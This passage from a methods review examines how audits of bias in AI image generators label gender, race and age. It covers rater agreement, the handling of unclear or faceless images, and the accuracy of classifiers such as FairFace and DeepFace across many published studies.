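| Gisselbaek and colleagues | 1,200 images of hospital leaders | 2 | 0.998 | 0.670 | 0.605 |
| Wiegand and colleagues | 9,060 images of patients | 2 per image, from 12 | 0.963 | 0.896 | 0.792 |
| Gisselbaek and colleagues | 1,200 images of anaesthesiologists | 3 | published separately | 0.13 to 0.87 | 0.04 at the lowest |
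| Gandhi and colleagues | 1,000 images of ophthalmologists | 2 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Choi and colleagues | 1,800 images of critical-care physicians | 2 | 0.44 to 0.87, attribute not stated | (same figures) | not rated |
| *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* | images of five occupations | 4 | 0.82 | 0.74 | not reported |
| *A Friendly Face* | 1,224 portraits | 3 | 0.75 to 0.92 | skin colour instead | 0.54 to 0.76 |
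| *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* | Sora 2 videos | 2 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

Raters agree most often about gender. The two reviewers who labelled images of hospital leaders disagreed about gender in only one of 1,200 images. They disagreed about ethnicity in 176 (14.7%) and about age in 226 (18.8%), even though the only age options were 40 or under and over 40. Age has the lowest kappa in every audit that reports figures for all three attributes.

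Agreement also depends on the generator. For the hospital leaders, the reviewers disagreed most about ethnicity in Midjourney's images (22.8%) and about age in Google Imagen's (27.8%). In *A Friendly Face*, the kappa for gender was 0.92 for DALL-E 2 but 0.75 for Stable Diffusion, whose pictures from late 2022 looked less like photographs. An audit that compares several generators may therefore have less reliable labels for one than for another, and a single kappa for the whole set wouldn't show the difference.

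The agreement figures for the critical-care images are hard to reconcile. Choi and colleagues report that their reviewers disagreed on under 3% of images, but they also give six kappas, without stating whether these refer to sex or race. The lowest, 0.44, is for Midjourney's images of adult critical-care physicians, of which the reviewers labelled 9.3% female and 43.3% non-White. With these shares, a kappa of 0.44 would mean that the reviewers disagreed on about 9% of those images if it refers to sex, and on more than a quarter if it refers to race.

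### Why kappa falls when one group dominates

Kappa depends on how mixed the images are as well as on how often the raters disagree. With two groups, and raters who use each label equally often, the formula for Cohen's kappa reduces to:

κ = 1 − d / (2s(1 − s))

Here d is the share of images on which the raters disagree, and s is the share of images in one of the groups. The term 2s(1 − s) is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 0.5 when the groups are the same size. As the groups become more unequal, it shrinks towards zero and the same d lowers kappa more. In each of the following invented examples, two raters label 100 images and agree on 95.

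| | Both say "man" | Both say "woman" | Raters differ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced images | 48 | 47 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mostly men | 92 | 3 | 5 | 0.52 |
| No agreed women | 95 | 0 | 5 | −0.02 |

Real audits show the same effect. The *AnimalFarm* raters agreed on 96.0% of their images, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.562 because one answer was much more common. The two coders of the Sora 2 videos agreed about age 89% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 because 88% of the figures fell in the 20–30 band. They agreed about race only 68% of the time, yet kappa was higher, at 0.53.

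A low kappa on a lopsided sample can reflect real disagreement about the smaller group, even when raters agree on most images. In the middle row of the table, the men's share is between 92% and 97% and the women's between 3% and 8%, depending on how the five disputed images are labelled. Men are the large majority either way, but the highest estimate for women is more than twice the lowest. An audit that reports how rarely a generator draws a group therefore needs good agreement on the few images that may show that group.

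Lee and colleagues report similar kappas for gender (0.88) and race (0.81), but combined with the published shares of each group, these imply that the raters disagreed about gender on roughly 16 of the 1,000 images and about race on roughly 59. These are estimates, because kappa was calculated before the raters discussed their disagreements and the shares afterward. The final number of Latino physicians was 11, and the group discussions of some 59 disputed faces could easily have doubled or halved it.

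The same calculation helps to explain the range from 0.13 to 0.87 in the anaesthesiology audit. The lowest value is for DALL-E 2's heads of department, whom the reviewers labelled White 96.0% of the time, and the highest is for Midjourney's obstetric anaesthesiologists, at 91.6% White. Both sets were mostly labelled White, so imbalance can't be the whole explanation. If the reviewers used the label White at about the same rate as each other, they would have agreed on about 93% of the heads of department and about 98% of the obstetric anaesthesiologists. They would therefore have disagreed more than three times as often on the heads of department, and the imbalance widened the gap between the two values.

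For the age of the same heads of department, the kappa was 0.04. The reviewers' answers were split between middle-aged (41.3%) and old (57.3%), so the low kappa is not an artifact of the formula. With those shares, a kappa of 0.04 means that any two reviewers agreed only about half the time, roughly as often as if they had guessed. The published age percentages for that prompt are therefore close to meaningless.

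Gandhi and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, because their two reviewers also rated 1,000 pictures of ophthalmologists from search engines. The kappa for age was 0.66 on the generated images and 0.81 on the search-engine pictures. About half of the gap arises because the generated doctors were more uniformly young (82% were under 50, against 73%), which lowers kappa even at the same rate of disagreement. The rest arises because the reviewers disagreed more often on the generated faces (10.2%) than on the others (7.8%). Generated faces may carry more contradictory signs of age, such as grey hair with smooth skin, but Gandhi and colleagues didn't test this.

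Reporting raw agreement beside kappa, as Gandhi and colleagues do, lets a reader separate the two causes. Reporting agreement for each label is better still. In the "mostly men" example, it would show that when one rater says "man", the other agrees 97% of the time, but when one says "woman", the other agrees only 55% of the time. *SoS* (2026), a study of how image generators respond to prompts in different languages, reports agreement this way for the cultures that its annotators saw in the images.

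### Who the raters are and what they are told

In a study by Osanami Törngren and colleagues, students in three countries gave different race labels to the same photographs of Latino people. For generated images, the evidence on raters' backgrounds is about other judgments, such as whether a picture is harmful or suits a culture.

*Just a strange pic* (2025) compared how different groups of people scored the harm in generated images. Women gave higher scores than men, and non-White raters' scores differed from White raters' scores. Women still gave higher scores after the researchers removed the images that depicted women, and the gap by race was nearly the same after they removed 200 images concerned with race or nationality. A difference between groups of raters can thus apply to every kind of image, in which case auditors can't avoid it by matching raters to the people shown.

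In *CulturalFrames* (2025), people in ten countries scored how well generated images matched their prompts, and the scores varied with the raters' country, age and gender. Raters aged 45 and over gave an average score of 0.68, compared with 0.75 from those aged 18 to 24. In Chile, women gave an average of 0.80 and men 0.68, but the gap was smaller in Germany, Brazil and Poland.

However, a rater's nationality only roughly predicts how they will judge an image. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), raters from the same country often disagreed. For an image of "a person in Switzerland", two French-speaking Swiss raters scored its coherence with the prompt 5 and 4, and a German-speaking Swiss rater gave it 1. The three *SoS* annotators, whom the researchers chose for their different cultural backgrounds, reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.551 when they named the culture an image showed. The researchers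 attributed the disagreement to the difficulty of the task. The annotators' different backgrounds could also explain it, and the study had no second group with a shared background to test this.

It is unclear how much of this applies to demographic labels. Gender labels are probably affected least, judging by the near-perfect kappas from international teams such as Wiegand and colleagues. Race labels are the obvious concern, because racial categories vary between countries.

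Two datasets of real photographs show how to test whether annotators' backgrounds affect their labels. *FACET* (2023) used annotators from the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) provides several annotations per image and each annotator's anonymised attributes, so anyone can test whether, for example, older annotators label age differently. Wiegand and colleagues had suitable raters for a similar test on generated images, but they published only one kappa per attribute for the whole team.

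Instructions matter too, although comparisons between audits are weak evidence because the images also differ. Reviewers who labelled images of hospital leaders had to divide people at age 40, close to the age many executives look. They disagreed almost twice as often as Gandhi and colleagues' reviewers, who divided mostly young-looking doctors at 50. The allowed answers also varied. Gandhi and colleagues' reviewers had to choose man or woman, whereas Beldagli and colleagues' reviewers could answer "unclear" and were told to judge sex by visual presentation and clothing.

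Training raters with worked examples and reference photographs, such as those in the Chicago Face Database, gives them a shared convention, which should raise agreement. It also makes them less like ordinary viewers. Practice sessions probably contributed to Wiegand and colleagues' high kappas for race and age, and nobody knows whether untrained viewers would have given the same labels.

### When raters agree and are both wrong

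Kappa stays high when both raters make the same mistake, and some common features of audits encourage shared mistakes. Raters who are also the study's authors usually know which result is expected. Two raters who know that a picture came from the prompt "nurse" may both read an ambiguous face as a woman's. Gisselbaek and colleagues tried to hide from their reviewers which model had made each image of a hospital leader. Hiding the occupation is harder, because the picture usually shows the uniform.

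Raters can also agree strongly because the images are stereotyped. In *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), three researchers sorted images into male, female and unknown, and their agreement was high. They attribute this mainly to how clearly and stereotypically the generators depicted gender. They disagreed more often about images from the generator whose output was more diverse. Agreement could therefore fall as generators become more varied, even if the raters do not get worse.

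Researchers sometimes check human labels against software. Agrawal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers*, compared their own consensus labels with DeepFace's and decided in advance that a match of 70% would validate the human labels. The match was 86.1% for sex, 80.0% for race and 78.6% for age, on the 103 of 160 faces that DeepFace detected. Gupta and Brown did the reverse and used a person to validate DeepFace. The two methods conflict, because each treats as the standard the kind of labels that the other is testing. The 70% threshold is also low for sex, where random labels would match about half the time.

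No audit described here had both a crowd and an expert pair label the same generated images, so the two can't be compared directly. Naik and Nushi, who had the crowd labels, report no kappa, but they did compare the crowd's results with those of the FairFace classifier. For DALL-E 2's occupation images, the correlation was 1 for gender, 0.95 for both of the age bands they could test, and 0.87 for the White share. They couldn't calculate it for any race other than White and Black because the generated images showed too few people from the other groups. These correlations can overstate agreement, because they would still be perfect if FairFace counted ten percentage points too many White people in every occupation. The workers had also learned the task from FairFace's examples, which may have made their labels more like the classifier's.

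Pairs of physicians have some advantages over crowd workers, since they take the task seriously, can discuss hard cases and leave a record of their disagreements. But medical training doesn't make them better at judging whether a face looks Latino, and two colleagues from one department are a narrow sample of the people who will see the picture. Three crowd workers are closer to that audience if they come from more than one country and have more than nine seconds to look at the picture.

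## Images that should get no label

Before a rater or a program labels an image, somebody has to decide whether it shows one person whose face is clear enough to label. A prompt for a doctor can also produce an empty corridor, a team of four, a surgeon seen from behind or a cartoon. An auditor may leave such images out, replace them with new ones, count them as a separate category or let the software label them anyway. These choices can lead to different percentages for each gender, age group or race, even for the same generator.

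### How many images are unclear

The most detailed evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, who wrote 100 prompts that all began "a photo of one real person". They continued with a profession (40 prompts), a personality trait (30), or an activity, an object or a place (10 each). The researchers included "one real" to avoid groups and stick figures. Three open generators, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3) and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, each generated 20 images per prompt, 6,000 in all.

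Three of the researchers first agreed on labelling rules, using 150 of the images. Two annotators then independently labelled every image male, female, unclear or "others", a category for cases outside the rules, such as a non-binary person. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.86. They discussed their disagreements, and if they still couldn't agree, they classed the image as unclear.

Although every prompt asked for one real person, 12.48% of the images were unclear. One prompt for a cleaner produced several people, one for a loyal person produced an image with nobody in it, and one for an ambitious person produced a figure seen from behind. Lyu and colleagues call these images "low-quality", though the term would also cover a sharp image of two cleaners.

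| Generator | Men | Women | Unclear | Men's share of clear images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 68.80% | 12.90% | 18.30% | 84.2% |
| SD3 | 72.80% | 20.00% | 7.20% | 78.4% |
| Dreamlike | 48.90% | 39.15% | 11.95% | 55.5% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Which generator has the highest percentage of men depends on whether unclear images are counted. SD3 has the highest percentage among all images, but SDXL has the highest among clear images because it drew more than twice as many unclear ones as SD3. An audit that publishes only one of these percentages should therefore also give the number of unclear images.

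If two people couldn't agree on someone's gender, the image went into the unclear group. When a program labels such a face "man", any test that uses these labels counts the answer as a failure to reject the image, not as a gender error. The accuracy figures below therefore leave out the hardest faces.

### The model bias score

Lyu and colleagues summarise each generator in one number, the model bias score:

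B = (1 / |P|) Σ_p |m_p − f_p| / (m_p + f_p)

Here P is the set of prompts, and m_p and f_p are the numbers of images labelled male and female for prompt p. A prompt with 15 images labelled male and 5 labelled female scores 0.5. The generator's score is the average over all prompts, from 0 (every prompt balanced) to 1 (every prompt yields only one gender). The score does not show which gender is more common, so a generator that draws only male bankers and only female nurses scores 1 for those two prompts.

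With the human labels, SDXL scored 0.752, SD3 0.730 and Dreamlike 0.631. Profession prompts were the most one-sided for SDXL (0.907) and SD3 (0.861). Of the 300 prompt-generator pairs, 95 produced only men among the clear images and six produced equal numbers of men and women.

### Seven labellers on the same images

Lyu and colleagues ran seven programs on the 6,000 images and measured separately how well each one rejected unclear images and how well it labelled the clear ones it kept. The last three columns give the share of those clear images that each program labelled correctly.

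| Labeller | Clear images kept | Unclear images rejected | Men correct | Women correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 0% | 97.45% | 90.15% | 95.45% |
| CLIP-Prob | 19.06% | 98.13% | 99.72% | 94.27% | 98.20% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 66.20% | 45.13% | 96.47% | 37.38% | 78.28% |
| BLIP-2 | 63.70% | 38.32% | 98.82% | 88.33% | 96.56% |
| Face++ | 97.94% | 71.24% | 98.12% | 77.06% | 91.58% |
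| MiVOLO | 98.90% | 14.95% | 98.80% | 81.44% | 94.01% |
| FairFace | 98.44% | 71.56% | 98.69% | 88.26% | 95.80% |
| CLIP-Enhance | 97.54% | 82.91% | 98.95% | 92.38% | 97.13% |

The last row shows the researchers' own program. The next table gives the bias score calculated from each program's labels, with the difference from the human score in brackets.

| Labeller | SDXL | SD3 | Dreamlike |
|---|---|---|---|
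| Human labels | 0.752 | 0.730 | 0.631 |
| CLIP | 0.686 (−8.78%) | 0.701 (−3.97%) | 0.600 (−4.91%) |
| CLIP-Prob | 0.820 (+9.04%) | 0.794 (+8.77%) | 0.801 (+26.95%) |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 0.813 (+8.11%) | 0.764 (+4.66%) | 0.718 (+13.80%) |
| BLIP-2 | 0.796 (+5.85%) | 0.755 (+3.42%) | 0.662 (+4.91%) |
| Face++ | 0.768 (+2.13%) | no result | 0.594 (−5.87%) |
| MiVOLO | 0.759 (+0.93%) | 0.716 (−1.92%) | 0.613 (−2.85%) |
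| FairFace | 0.763 (+1.46%) | 0.726 (−0.55%) | 0.596 (−5.55%) |
| CLIP-Enhance | 0.756 (+0.53%) | 0.721 (−1.23%) | 0.628 (−0.47%) |

CLIP labels every image, even unclear ones, which tends to lower the measured bias. If a prompt yields 16 clear images, all of men, and four unclear ones that CLIP splits evenly between "man" and "woman", the bias score falls from 1 to 0.8. CLIP underestimated the bias most for SDXL, which produced the most unclear images, and least for SD3, which produced the fewest. CLIP's mistakes on clear images probably contributed too.

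CLIP-Prob, by contrast, discards too many images. Besides applying its 90% cut-off, it removes images without a detectable face. Its developers had reported 98% agreement with human annotators, and Lyu and colleagues found 98.2%. But this is the accuracy on the images it kept, and it kept only 19% of the clear ones. Its labels also put the generators in the wrong order, ranking Dreamlike as the second most biased when it was the least.

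Part of this error would occur with any method that discards most of the images, because the bias score uses the absolute difference between the counts and small samples are rarely balanced. CLIP-Prob kept about 1,000 images across 300 pairings of prompt and generator, an average of just over three each. A fair generator would score about 0.18 with 20 images per prompt, 0.38 with four and 0.50 with three. A prompt that yields only men scores 1 however many images remain. Heavy discarding therefore inflates the score most for the least biased generator, which fits the 27% overestimate for Dreamlike.

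The pictures that pass the cut-off are likely to show conventional-looking men and women, so discarding the rest would make a generator look more stereotyped, even if plenty of images remained.

BLIP-2, which answers a typed question, gave a usable label for 63.70% of the clear images and 61.68% of the unclear ones. The rates are so close that a missing answer is almost no help in telling whether an image is clear. CLIP-Uncertain can leave an image unlabelled by matching it to a caption about "a person with an uncertain gender", but it still labelled more than half of the unclear images. It also discarded a third of the clear ones and, among those it kept, labelled most of the women as men.

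FairFace and Face++ did much better because they depend on face detection. FairFace kept 98.4% of the clear images and rejected 71.6% of the unclear ones. MiVOLO detects people rather than faces, so it can accept a figure seen from behind, and it rejected only 15% of the unclear images. Face++ returned no predictions for SD3's images.

MiVOLO's bias scores were nevertheless closer to the human scores than FairFace's for two of the three generators. Errors on different prompts can cancel out in an average, so Lyu and colleagues also compared the scores prompt by prompt, using a signed version that runs from −1 (only women) to +1 (only men). MiVOLO's average gap from the human score was 0.158 for SDXL, 0.073 for SD3 and 0.209 for Dreamlike. FairFace's gaps were smaller, at 0.092, 0.053 and 0.108. With 20 images per prompt, changing one label from "man" to "woman" moves the signed score by 0.1,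 so a gap of 0.209 amounts to about two wrong labels per prompt, all in the same direction. The prompt-by-prompt comparison is the better basis for choosing a labeller when an auditor publishes a figure for each occupation.

### The combined labeller

Lyu and colleagues built CLIP-Enhance from the parts that had worked. It processes an image in four steps:

1. The face detector that FairFace uses looks for a face, and the program rejects the image if there is none.
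2. YOLOv8, a program that locates objects, draws a box around each person. If the second-largest box is more than half the size of the largest, CLIP-Enhance rejects the image.
3. The program crops the image to the main person.
4. CLIP labels the crop "man" or "woman".

The 50% rule keeps a portrait with a small figure in the background and rejects a picture of two colleagues side by side. CLIP-Enhance rejected about 85 more unclear images than FairFace, but also about 47 more clear ones. CLIP-Enhance's bias scores were within 1.23% of the human scores for all three generators, and its prompt-by-prompt gaps were the smallest of any program, at 0.065, 0.048 and 0.073.

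The researchers designed and tested the combination of a face detector and a rule for groups on the same 6,000 images, so it may do somewhat worse on images from other generators. It also still labelled about 128 of the 749 unclear images. But it takes little work to use, and the detector alone gives most of the gain.

### Replacing rejected images

Some audits generate a new picture for each one they reject, as Lee and colleagues did in their audit of physicians. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* did this on a much larger scale. The study prompted eight open generators for front-facing, photorealistic portraits of people showing one of six emotions or with no emotion specified, and collected 1,000 faces for each combination, 56,000 in all. Whenever FairFace's detector found no face, the study discarded the image and generated another. It reports the rejection rates, some of which appear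 below.

| Generator | No emotion | Happy | Sad | Angry | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Proteus | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| SD3 (version 3.5) | 0.5% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 5.7% | 20.7% |
| SANA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Hunyuan | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Qwen | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| Kolors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
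| Wan2.1 | 1.8% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 3.0% | 29.1% |

Fear caused the most rejections for several generators, mainly because they drew frightened people with both hands over their faces. For Proteus, SANA and Kolors, anger caused more rejections than fear.

A person who covers their face may still have visible hair, clothes and hands, and a viewer will often see a frightened woman or a frightened man. If the generator draws women in that pose more often than men, the detector removes more women. The size of the resulting error is:

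published share − share in all images = d × (a − r)

Here d is the rejection rate, a is the group's share among accepted images and r is its share among rejected ones. If women were 30% of Wan2.1's accepted fearful faces and 60% of the rejected images (invented numbers), then with d at 29.1% they would make up 38.7% of all the generated images, but the audit would report 30%.

Dropping the rejected images without replacing them would leave the same error. Replacing them gives each emotion equal weight when the researchers pool their results, but it also makes the loss easy to miss, because every combination ends up with exactly 1,000 faces.

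Under the formula, the error can also never exceed d. One of the study's main findings is that negative emotions shift the faces towards men. For disgust, the shift was 0.26 for the four Western generators and 0.40 for the four Chinese ones. The highest rejection rate for disgust was 4.5%, so discards can't explain shifts that large. For fear, discards could substantially affect the results for SD3 and Wan2.1. To find out, somebody would have to label the people in the rejected pictures.

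Unclear images can also be more common for one gender. *Strike a POSE* (2026), an audit of how four open generators depict men and women at work, includes a method for reducing stereotypes that softens the visual signs of gender. In a second program's descriptions of the images, 21% of the women were ambiguous with the method and 13% without it. Suppose an auditor starts with 100 pictures of women and 100 of men and discards the ambiguous ones, none of which show men. Women would make up 44.1% of the remaining images with the method and 46.5% without it. The method could therefore appear to make women rarer, although the generator drew 100 each time.

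### Cartoons and drawings

Prompts that ask for a photograph can still return illustrations, and auditors handle these differently. Naik and Nushi had their crowd workers mark cartoons. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* relied on its face detector, which it reports excludes cartoon-style images. The detector probably does exclude heavily stylised images, but one that looks for eyes, a nose and a mouth may accept a fairly realistic drawing.

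Other studies try to prevent cartoons through the prompt. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, collected 3,200 images from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". The word "photorealistic" was meant to discourage illustrations and stylised characters. This avoids discarding images and the errors that discarding introduces, but the results then apply only to photorealistic pictures. A generator might draw a different mix of people in a children's-book style, and such an audit would not detect it.

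### Software that always returns a label

By default, DeepFace stops with an error if it finds no face in a picture. If the user switches off the enforce_detection setting, it instead treats the whole picture as a face and labels it, so an empty office can be labelled "Man".

Gupta and Brown ran DeepFace with this setting off and report that it detected faces in all 8,100 of their images (8,000 from Stable Diffusion and 100 from an OpenAI model). But with the setting off, DeepFace returns a label for every picture, so this result is not evidence that every image contained a face. Their prompts included "a person working as a" followed by an occupation, which doesn't specify a visible face. FairFace's detector found no usable face in about 10% of Lyu and colleagues' images, which came partly from the same family of generators.

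Gupta and Brown report that men make up 76.4% of their 8,000 Stable Diffusion images. If 10% of the images had no readable face, the men's share of the rest would be between 73.8% and 84.9%, depending on how DeepFace labelled the faceless ones. Their conclusion that the generators draw mostly men would still hold, but the figures for single occupations, each based on 100 images per generator, could change more. Their check of 50 images by hand doesn't settle how many were faceless, because even if 10% were, a random sample of 50 would contain two or fewer of them about one time in nine.

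DeepFace gives a confidence of zero when it has used the whole picture, so an auditor can check for this directly. Serengil's *deepface*, the program's documentation, recommends the face detectors RetinaFace and MTCNN where accuracy matters, but the default is OpenCV, which is faster.

Vision-language models that answer questions can also be told not to guess. *ContextBias* (2026) uses a vision model to describe each visibly distinct person in an image and a software agent to copy the description into a form with fixed fields. It instructs the agent to write "unknown" wherever evidence is missing. This doesn't help if the vision model has already guessed, for example that a figure seen from behind is a man, because the agent will copy the guess into the form. BLIP-2's results show that the images a model gives no answer for aren't necessarily the unclear ones, so an auditor would have to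 compare the "unknown" entries with human judgments.

### Several people in one picture

Lyu and colleagues reject pictures of several people because one label can't describe them all. That is reasonable when the prompt asks for one person. A prompt such as "a group of nurses" needs a different method, and Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön label every face that the detector finds. They then measure two things. The first, the deviation ratio, pools the faces from all images and measures how far any group is from an equal share, with 0 for perfect balance and 1 for a single group. The second measures the mix within each image:

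H = −(1 / log min(n, 8)) Σ_g p_g log p_g

n is the number of faces in the image and p_g is the share of them in group g, one of eight combinations of race and gender. H is 0 if everyone belongs to the same group and 1 if they are as mixed as possible. An image of three people, two of them in the same group, scores 0.58.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. For the generator FLUX.1-Dev, the deviation ratio for race was 0.748, meaning that about 81% of the faces belonged to a single one of the four race groups. Embedding Arithmetic, an existing correction method, cut the ratio to 0.079, which put every group within about six points of 25%. But H fell from 0.524 to 0.285, because the method pushes everyone in a picture towards the same group. It might produce one picture of four Black nurses and another of four Asian nurses. An audit that gave each picture one label would record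 the large improvement in the deviation ratio but not the fall in H.

Discarding group pictures can hide bias too. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön cite a test by Wan and Chang in which more than 74% of DALL-E 3's images of two people with contrasting social identities showed gender stereotypes about occupations. DALL-E 3 could produce counter-stereotypical images when the prompt asked for one person.

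Unclear images remain a problem when faces are counted, because individual people in a scene can be unclear too. If one of three nurses has her back to the viewer, the detector finds two faces, and H is calculated from only those two. If it finds only one face, the formula divides by zero (log 1 is 0), and the auditor has to exclude the picture or choose a value for it.

Counting faces also overstates the amount of evidence. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön generated 4,500 images of two, three or four people for each method and generator, or up to 13,500 faces. People in the same image tend to resemble one another, so these faces give a less precise estimate than the same number of separate portraits would. A margin of error that treats every face as independent would be too narrow.

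## Error rates of gender labels

In Lyu and colleagues' test on generated images, FairFace labelled 88% of the women correctly. In October 2026, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön reported that it had labelled the gender of 99.7% of generated faces correctly. Both teams used FairFace's own classifier, but with different images and different reference labels. An auditor who wants to quote an error rate has to decide which test is closer to the audit.

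### One program, two scores

Lyu and colleagues did not specify gender in their prompts and relied on human labels. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön instead named the gender in each prompt and treated it as the correct label. They used FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to generate images for all eight combinations of two genders and four races. FairFace mislabelled the gender of only five or six of the resulting 1,832 face crops.

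The mix of men and women doesn't explain the gap. FairFace labels men more accurately, so a test set with few women would lower its error rate, but half of Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's prompts asked for women. Even if every mistake was on an image of a woman, the error rate for women would be about 0.6%, compared with almost 12% in Lyu and colleagues' test.

The wording of the prompt is a more likely cause. A generator given the word "women" has to make gender visible, and tends to use the most conventional signs, such as long hair and make-up. When the prompt mentions only a cleaner or a hiker, the face may be half hidden by a cap or turned to the side. Lyu and colleagues' annotators could still judge such a person by body and clothes, but FairFace uses only the face. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's check on the number of faces would also have removed many images with faces at awkward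 angles.

*Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023) helps separate the effect of the prompt from that of the reference labels. Its prompts named the person's gender ("a Middle Eastern female construction worker"), but people labelled a sample of the images. CLIP's labels matched the human ones with very high precision and recall for both men and women. On Lyu and colleagues' images, which people had also labelled, CLIP mislabelled about one woman in ten. Using human labels as the reference therefore isn't enough to produce low scores, though the two studies used different generators, which could explain part of the difference.

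Gender is harder to label in photographs of real faces than in generated images whose prompts name a gender. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* reports that FairFace correctly labelled 97.0% of 739 photographs from the Chicago Face Database and 99.2% of 40,000 generated portraits whose prompts specified gender, race and age. The difference would be expected if image generators exaggerate the signs of gender.

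Some generators may draw people with strongly marked sex characteristics even when the prompt doesn't mention gender. *Beyond the Prompt* reports this pattern, and no androgynous figures, in 15,000 pictures of hospital staff from six generators, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. FairFace might score well above 88% on those pictures, but the researchers didn't test a classifier. Lyu and colleagues' figure is still more relevant to an audit with open prompts, though their three generators date from 2024 or earlier.

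### Comparing classifiers when the prompt names the gender

Accuracy depends much more on the choice of program than one would expect from the 99% figures. The table shows the share of faces whose gender each program labelled correctly.

| Test pictures | Number | FairFace | DeepFace | InsightFace | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of real people (*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*) | 739 | 97.0% | 81.5% | 86.7% | not tested |
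| Generated portraits from eight generators (same study) | 40,000 | 99.2% | 81.3% | 77.5% | not tested |
| Generated face crops from two generators (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön) | 1,832 | 99.7% | 92.7% | not tested | 99.9% |

DeepFace mislabelled about 134 of the 1,832 crops, and CLIP mislabelled one or two. DeepFace did much worse on the 40,000 portraits, possibly because a fifth of the prompts for them asked for a girl or boy under ten, whose gender is harder to see in a face, whereas Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön asked for men and women. FairFace coped with the children and DeepFace perhaps did not, but the published figures don't break gender accuracy down by age.

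DeepFace also accounts for nearly all of the disagreement in the smaller test. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön report kappas of 0.85 to 1.00 between pairs of programs. A program that is wrong on 7.3% of an evenly split set would have a kappa of about 0.85 with a nearly perfect program (1 − 0.073 / 0.5). By the same arithmetic, alpha for gender across all three programs should be about 0.90, a little lower than the 0.94 they report. They may have left some faces out of their calculation.

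In pictures of two people, a labeller can also make an error by labelling the wrong person. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (2024), Wan and Chang used crowd workers for their main labels and tested two programs as possible replacements. FairFace agreed well with the workers, but BLIP, an earlier version of the question-answering model BLIP-2, had almost no agreement with them. Much of the difference is probably because BLIP had to find the right person in the whole picture, while FairFace labels one face at a time.

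### Women drawn with negative traits

In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) showed how far the accuracy of gender labels can fall for particular kinds of faces, even when the prompt names the gender. They generated 13,200 faces with each of two versions of Stable Diffusion, 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, using prompts of the form "Front photo of a [attribute] [race] [gender]". The attributes were attractive, intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy, plus the "un-" form of each, and the races were Asian, Black and White. "Neutral" prompts left out the attribute. They generated 200 images for each combination.

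InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace each labelled every picture after it was cropped to the face. A label counted as correct if it matched the gender in the prompt. The next table shows the results for the neutral prompts. Each cell covers 200 faces, so one face is half a percentage point.

| Classifier and generator | Asian women | Black women | White women | Asian men | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
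| InsightFace, version 2.1 | 90.0% | 39.5% | 57.0% | 86.0% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| InsightFace, version 3.5 | 98.0% | 58.5% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| DeepFace, version 2.1 | 61.0% | 32.5% | 56.0% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| DeepFace, version 3.5 | 77.5% | 58.5% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FairFace, version 2.1 | 100% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FairFace, version 3.5 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

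DeepFace rarely labelled men as women, but it labelled two-thirds of the Black women from version 2.1 as men. FairFace was at least 95% accurate for every group. For neutral women from version 2.1, Doh and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 80.9% for InsightFace, but the three figures in the table average 62.2%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the InsightFace results for that generator are less reliable than the rest.

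The attribute in the prompt made a larger difference than race. For women's faces from version 2.1, accuracy was as follows.

| Attribute | InsightFace | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 84.8% | 68.7% |
| Unhappy | 28.5% | 11.3% |
| Intelligent | 76.2% | 64.0% |
| Unintelligent | 32.8% | 18.5% |

DeepFace labelled about 532 of the 600 unhappy women as men. Random guessing would have mislabelled only about half, so DeepFace's errors were systematic. FairFace's accuracy on women varied much less, from 91.3% for unhappy faces to 100% for attractive ones.

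Gender labels were more accurate on the newer generator's images for some attributes and less accurate for others. DeepFace's accuracy on "unintelligent" women rose from 18.5% to 65.0%, but on unhappy women it stayed at 9.7%. InsightFace's accuracy fell to 12.3% for unhappy women and 49.2% for unattractive women. Among Black women, it correctly labelled only two of the 200 unhappy faces and 20 of the 200 unattractive ones. Its accuracy fell less for Asian women, and the results for White women were mixed. FairFace correctly labelled every woman with a positive attribute and between 88.7% and 99.7% of those with a negative one.

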